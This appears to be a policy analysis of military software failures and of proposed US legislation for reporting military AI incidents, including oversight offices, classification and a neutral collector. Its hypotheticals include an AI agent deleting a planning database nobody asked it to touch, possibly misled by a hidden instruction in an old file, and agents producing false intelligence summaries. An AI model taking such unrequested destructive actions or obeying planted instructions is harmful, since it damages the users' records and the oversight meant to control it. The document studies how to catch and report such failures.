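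Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents: developers produce confusing controls, they don't discover how people will really use the system, and users find dangers too late for them to be fixed cheaply. A Patriot failure in 1991 illustrates the second. Technicians knew that the system lost accuracy if it ran for a long time and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they assumed crews would restart the computer. An Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers.

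The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display had no indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued for one in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting that lasted a few hours. The Pentagon's 153-page investigation report referred to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA.

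Ding attributes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to the same method. Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew was confused about which station was controlling the ship. Sailors disliked the touch screens that had replaced mechanical controls, and regularly disabled them to avoid accidental turns. The designers had not consulted the Navy's experts on how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

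Ding's positive example is the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul in August 2021. Air Force planners scheduled the flights with software that Kessel Run, the service's own software unit, had built in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the software, Kessel Run's engineers tested repairs on a copy, asked the planners what they needed, and installed several fixes within 12 hours.

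The argument is persuasive about individual design flaws but weaker as a general theory. Ding compares three waterfall failures with one success for the newer method, which lasted 17 days. He acknowledges that limit, and that other causes were present, such as the McCain crew's acute fatigue and poor training on the system. A fair test would also include waterfall systems that worked and quickly updated systems that failed.

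SUBSAFE seems to contradict Ding because it relies on fixed requirements and paperwork, but he accepts that such methods may suit hardware, whose faults are easier to predict. Like Kessel Run, the submarine program also put the people building the system in contact with its users. According to Sullivan, many designers and senior managers routinely sail on a new submarine's trials, so they hear from the crew and share the risk.

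### Whether user feedback survives classification

Classification rarely separated users from developers in Ding's cases. Removing secrecy would not have fixed the problems with Aegis or the touch screens, because Aegis was built under a Pentagon software standard that limited how much designers and users could work together, and asking sailors about touch screens required no security clearance.

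Feedback can also work within the military. Kessel Run's engineers belonged to the same service as the planners, and liaison officers carried requests between them. But having the developer's staff on site is not enough. Raytheon had staff with the Patriot battalion in Kuwait, and they could not explain the false tracks when the commander demanded an answer. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the tracks for practice.

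When a developer cannot see how its model performs on a classified network, users' comments come too late to affect the model, much as they did with Aegis. Anthropic is in this position. OpenAI's agreement might allow cleared engineers to read the logs, which would be closer to the Kabul arrangement.

### Which conditions hold for AI agents

The table compares the submarine program with the Patriot in 2003 and with AI agents. Its last column is partly inference.

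| Condition | SUBSAFE | Patriot in 2003 | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable owner | Naval Sea Systems Command | Nobody owned the whole identification problem | Developers, contractors, portal managers and commands each control a part |
| Narrow scope | Flooding and the ability to surface | Software, training, radios and air routes all mattered | Very broad, unless limited to certain actions |
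| Power to stop | Any of three offices can block certification | Crews could fire in self-defense throughout the invasion | Easy for one office; unclear across commands |
| Proof before use | Signed records of work and tests | The Army fielded software with known faults | Tests on a sample of tasks |
| Stable design | A submarine serves for decades | Software upgrades over many years | A model may last only months |

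The power to stop is easiest to transfer when little is at stake. After Thresher sank, the Navy kept its submarines at sea but limited their depth, which removed much of the danger. A supply office can similarly let an agent read stock records but not overwrite them. Stopping would be most valuable in wartime, but that is also when commanders would have the strongest reasons to continue. A Patriot battery that held its fire might have let a chemical warhead through, and a commander who relies on an agent to find targets could face a similar choice.

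Frequent new versions undermine certification. When workers repair a pipe, SUBSAFE requires them to recertify what they touched, because the rest of the submarine has not changed. Training a new model can change its behavior on any task, so a clean record for the old version proves little about the new one. Suppose that evaluators want to be 95% confident that an agent merges similar part numbers less than once in 1,000 tasks. They would need about 3,000 trials without an error, since

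$$0.999^{2995} \approx 0.05$$

The trials would also have to be independent and resemble real work. A computer could generate and grade trials involving part numbers overnight. But if the task were choosing between two buildings on a classified target list, people might have to prepare each trial by hand, and then repeat all 3,000 for the next model.

Most users of military agents could share a rule as narrow as SUBSAFE's, for example that no agent may delete records that lack a backup, so use by many commands is a smaller obstacle than it seems. It is an obstacle because agents serve clerks, analysts and planners who have little in common, whereas the submarine force has one kind of mission and trains everyone to the same standard. Ordinary software can enforce such a rule, so it would still work after the model changed. It would not catch false statements in intelligence summaries, just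 as SUBSAFE does not prevent fires.

Of the conditions for learning from failure, the one AI agents most clearly lack is an office responsible for them, and classification makes such an office harder to establish. Naval Sea Systems Command can audit any yard that works on a submarine. An office responsible for agents would need the same access to every classified compartment that runs them.

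## Proposals for reporting military AI incidents

The House defense bill for fiscal 2027 would make one official responsible for collecting reports of AI failures across the Pentagon. Two Senate bills would require AI developers to tell the Pentagon about thefts, weaknesses and alarming model behavior. None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The fiscal 2026 defense law has no comparable system for reporting AI incidents.

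### What each text requires

The House program is in Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Gillibrand drafted one of the Senate bills alone in May and proposed the other with Banks in October.

| | House program | Gillibrand's bill | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Harm, near misses, breaches of approved limits, materially worse performance, exploitable weaknesses | Theft, spying, tampering, serious vulnerabilities, worrying behavior not already disclosed | Security incidents, material vulnerabilities, worrying behavior |
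| Who reports | Troops, civilian staff and contractors may; unclear who must | Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon | AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more |
| To whom | One official chosen by the secretary | The under secretary for research and engineering, then at least six other offices | The Pentagon |
| How fast | "Prompt" | 72 hours or seven days | 72 hours or seven days |
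| Protection | No retaliation for a good-faith report alone; procedures to protect sensitive information | Procedures to protect sensitive information | Unclear |
| Who sees the results | Congress, once a year; others "as appropriate" | The armed services committees, within seven days | Unclear |

The House draft covers the widest range of everyday failures. The designated official would put reports into a standard form, look for trends and send out alerts. The official would also decide whether each case needs a response from the whole department, one program or a local office. A written corrective plan is mandatory only in department-wide cases, and the draft does not provide for a central response to local ones. A single report of merged part numbers would look local, so the official would have to upgrade it if similar reports arrived from other offices.

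The draft also calls for a way to share logs and information about models when analysts need them. It does not specify whether developers may see the logs, so officials could share them only with the Pentagon's own analysts.

The U.S. Senate bill that Gillibrand drafted alone would require companies to report incidents through a contract clause, which the department would add to existing contracts within 90 days. Companies would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, foreign spying, a compromised supplier or tampering with training data, and seven days for a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior. The report would identify the affected model, assess the effect on military missions and list what the company had done so far. The department would also have to notify Congress of incidents that its own staff discovered, but it would not have to notify the developer.

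Gillibrand's bill would also require a senior official to confirm, before the department used AI to support lethal targeting, that the system kept logs good enough for an investigation. If an agent then nominated the wrong building as a target, investigators should at least have a record of how it happened.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill uses the same two deadlines, according to Vincent, and adds routine disclosure. Large contractors would have to describe their security practices, including who has access to their models' weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. The secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

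Under both Senate bills, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the problem or realizes that it is material. A company that never searches its records would therefore have little to report. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, so a company bound by a seven-day deadline could have reported such a break-in seven months after it happened and still complied.

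The fiscal 2026 law deals mostly with assessing and securing models. Section 1533 created a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to develop a standard way of assessing the department's models. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the team has until June 2027 to finish the method, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Without incident reports, the team will have to guess which failures to test for.

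A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so an agent with 40 users in a secret compartment would not qualify. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold warn in *The NDAA* (2026) that some of the most powerful systems could have very few users.

Other sections of the law cover threats such as poisoned training data and *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The law also created a task force on *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). After a failure, the supply technician could use a sandbox to run her unclassified imitation of the parts task many times without endangering real stock records, although the law does not require this.

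### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House committee approved its defense bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House passed a version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Amendments may have changed the reporting program since the May draft.

The Senate moved more slowly. A committee approved its own rules for AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But Democrats blocked the defense bill on July 14 because they objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

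Later evidence of the bill's status is indirect. In September, POGO (2026) described it as almost done. A month later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged lawmakers to add safeguards to it. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cited the Senate version by its bill number, which suggests that the bill had not yet become law.

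Gillibrand introduced her own bill, *S. 4656* (2026), in the U.S. Senate on June 2, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Neither it nor the Banks–Gillibrand bill is publicly known to have received a vote. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless lawmakers pass them or add them to another bill.

The annual defense bill is the obvious way to pass these proposals, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Basumallik and colleagues noted in July that the House and Senate versions included provisions on reporting AI incidents. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's legislation on reporting insider threats as part of his work on the defense bill. The House Rules Committee (2026) also received an amendment in June that would have the secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider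 threats at AI contractors. Parts of the Banks–Gillibrand bill could therefore become law through the defense bill even if the Banks–Gillibrand bill itself does not pass.

### Two errors under the House and Senate texts

The House draft would cover the deleted planning database. Losing the flight schedules is unintended operational harm, so nobody would have to decide whether data counts as property, as safety officers do under the mishap rules. The report would go to the same place whatever the cause. If a hidden instruction in an old file misled the agent, the deletion would still be an incident, and the weakness would be a reportable vulnerability. The planner could report the deletion the same day, before anyone knew the cause. If nine other bases reported similar deletions, the official could warn every base to restrict its agents' permissions.

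The false intelligence summary would probably count as a near miss, but only if the analyst judged the possible harm "significant". She might still correct the sentence without reporting it.

If everyone reported such errors, the program might receive more reports than it could process. About half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day. If each filed one report a month, the total would be six million a year. The department would need a quicker way to count routine errors, such as a button that submits the log automatically, and could ask for written accounts only in serious cases.

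Reporting an error does not guarantee that other users hear about it, because the House draft lets officials share lessons "as appropriate". Congress would receive an unclassified annual report on the number of cases, the main trends and the corrective actions, and the law on posting reports to Congress might require it to be published online. An outsider could then learn that false summaries were a growing problem, but a hospital using the same model would probably need more detail to know what to check.

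The Banks–Gillibrand bill would probably not cover the false summary. Developers already acknowledge that their models produce false information, so another example is unlikely to be a material discovery. The developer also might not be able to see the error if it occurred on a classified network.

The deleted database is closer to what the bill covers. A deletion that nobody requested could count as an unprompted autonomous action, and a hidden instruction that fools the agent could reveal a material vulnerability. But the company would have to learn of the deletion first.

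The Senate bill would be more useful if the failure happened to a civilian customer first. Suppose the agent had deleted a bank's database and the developer judged the fault to be material. The developer would report it to the Pentagon within seven days, and the Pentagon could warn the air base before its planner made a similar request. The House program would complement the Senate bill by collecting what military users notice, while the bill covers what companies notice. Neither clearly requires the Pentagon to give the military's evidence to the developer.

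### Sharing the lesson without the secret

An official who receives a Secret report may need to warn people who are not allowed to read it. The simplest solution is an unclassified summary that leaves out the details of the mission.

Suppose an agent summarizing intelligence reports wrote that a militia had left a village, when the original report said only that it planned to leave. A full account of the error would include the village, the sources and the unit that requested the summary. A version without those details could say, "When summarizing several reports, this model version described a planned movement as completed. Check all movements against the original reports." If the version number were attached, another office would know what to watch for, and the developer could start testing for the fault right away.

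Stripping secret details from a report works less well when those details are part of the cause of the failure, as they might be for the wrongly nominated building. A report can also identify a program without naming it. If only one program uses an agent to schedule satellites, the words "while scheduling satellites" reveal which program it was. The person who strips the report could describe the task more vaguely, or wait for a similar report from another program and combine the two, but waiting would delay the warning.

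The Pentagon is about to test AI that helps decide what is classified. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system within six months. In his memo, Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in "stovepipes". An August notice to industry had described high error rates and frequent over-classification.

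A tool like this could mark the sentence about the village and leave the rest of the report open. But it could miss a sensitive detail and repeat the mistake in hundreds of reports. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that faster declassification could also make it easier for adversaries to piece secrets together. A person should therefore check the summaries, at least when they come from compartments.

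Engineers at the developer who hold security clearances might write better incident summaries than most officials, because they know which details matter for diagnosing a failure. A cautious official might delete the exact wording of a prompt even though that wording caused the error. An engineer who had read the full log could instead write a harmless example that triggers the same error, which colleagues without clearances could use.

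The House draft's provision on sharing logs could support this if the final rules included developers. It would favor companies that already have clearances, which can be slow to get (Anthropic's took 18 months). The engineers would also need to be admitted to each compartment whose logs they read.

### A neutral collector

Civil aviation has a well-tested way to collect reports from people who fear punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA pilots.

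The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Experienced analysts read each report, contact the reporter if they need more information, and alert the FAA or others to urgent dangers. They remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and add many of the reports to a public database. A pilot who accidentally broke a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

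Most reports to the system are voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. NASA also can't order an airline or the FAA to fix anything.

A military version of aviation's near-miss reporting would be harder to run. A pilot can usually report a near miss from home because nothing about it is secret. A clerk who works on a Secret network might have to file the report on that network, where only cleared analysts could read it. Removing the clerk's name would not be enough to protect her, because analysts would still need the log, which could identify her and her mission.

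One solution would be to assign each group of compartments a cleared reader, who would keep the logs, strip the reports and pass the stripped versions to a central office with no power to discipline anyone. By the earlier pooling calculation, a reader covering even four compartments would recognize a recurring fault much sooner than readers covering one each. If the central office noticed three similar reports from different groups, it could ask the readers to compare the logs.

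### Objections to the proposals

Contractors have reason to worry about how much work reporting would require. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the law firm Wiley called the House definitions "incredibly broad" and noted that the draft does not define the harms it covers. Wiley also suggested that companies might become reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

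The concern about unfinished models is reasonable. The House draft covers development and testing, and the purpose of testing is to find failures. If companies had to report every failure, they might do less testing with the Pentagon. The department could avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to report a failure during development only when it suggests a fault in a model already in use.

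The Banks–Gillibrand bill limits the burden by exempting companies with smaller contracts. But the company that built the supply office's agent could easily be exempt, even if the developer of the underlying model was not.

Another objection is that foreign spies would want the database. The House draft leaves the secretary to write procedures for protecting sensitive reports. If programs kept their own logs and the central office held only accounts with the sensitive details removed, a single theft would do less damage. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would create another target for spies, a list of people with access to a model's weights. The list could help the Pentagon find spies, but it could also help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit.

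After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. It is unclear which incidents would qualify. The channel is presumably meant to keep either government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, so it would not be used to share lessons from minor failures. But Chinese officials could conceivably hear about a serious failure before the model's developer does.

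People who report failures may also get less protection than they expect. Under the House draft, the department may not punish someone "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley saw this wording as a weakness for contractors, and it could affect military staff too. Suppose the planner reports that he let the agent delete anything on the drive, and investigators confirm this from the log. His commander could discipline him based on the log, even though nobody would have looked at it without his report.

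The draft does not promise to keep the planner's name or statement confidential, although a safety board can make that promise in an aviation case. The ban on retaliation also appears to apply only to the department, so a contractor could still fire an employee for reporting a fault unless another whistleblower law prevented it.

Gillibrand's bill would send companies' reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, the position Emil Michael held when he wrote the memorandum warning about Anthropic, and a copy to the contracting officer for the company's contract. These officials need to know about a dangerous model, but they can also influence whether the Pentagon keeps buying it. A developer might therefore decide that a borderline case was not material and not report it.

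### Who would run the program

The House draft lets the secretary choose the official. The chief digital and AI officer would have some advantages, because under another section of the draft that officer would set up a registry of the model versions on the department's shared platforms. If a version proved faulty, the officer would know which platforms ran it.

But the same officer would also be responsible for meeting the 30-day target for new models, and a serious incident report could be a reason to delay. Hegseth's January strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An officer who took that literally might be slow to restrict a popular model.

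The services' safety centers would have less of a conflict of interest. They have trained investigators and experience with confidential testimony, but they would probably need to hire people who understand language models. The central office for special access programs is better placed to read reports from compartmented programs, but its main job is to oversee secret programs, not to investigate failures. The secretary could ask the safety centers to run the reporting program and cleared officials in the central office to supply reports stripped of sensitive details.

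The Pentagon's responsible-AI office seems to have the most relevant mission, but GAO found that it had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). It may have hired more since. If one in every 1,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users filed a report each month, three people would have to read 1,700 reports a month, or about 27 each per working day. They would also have to obtain the logs, look for patterns and check whether the fixes worked.

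Section 1501 of the House draft specifies no staff or budget for the program. Congress also gave no dedicated staff or money to the steering committee on advanced AI that the fiscal 2026 law required the department to create by April 1. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed.
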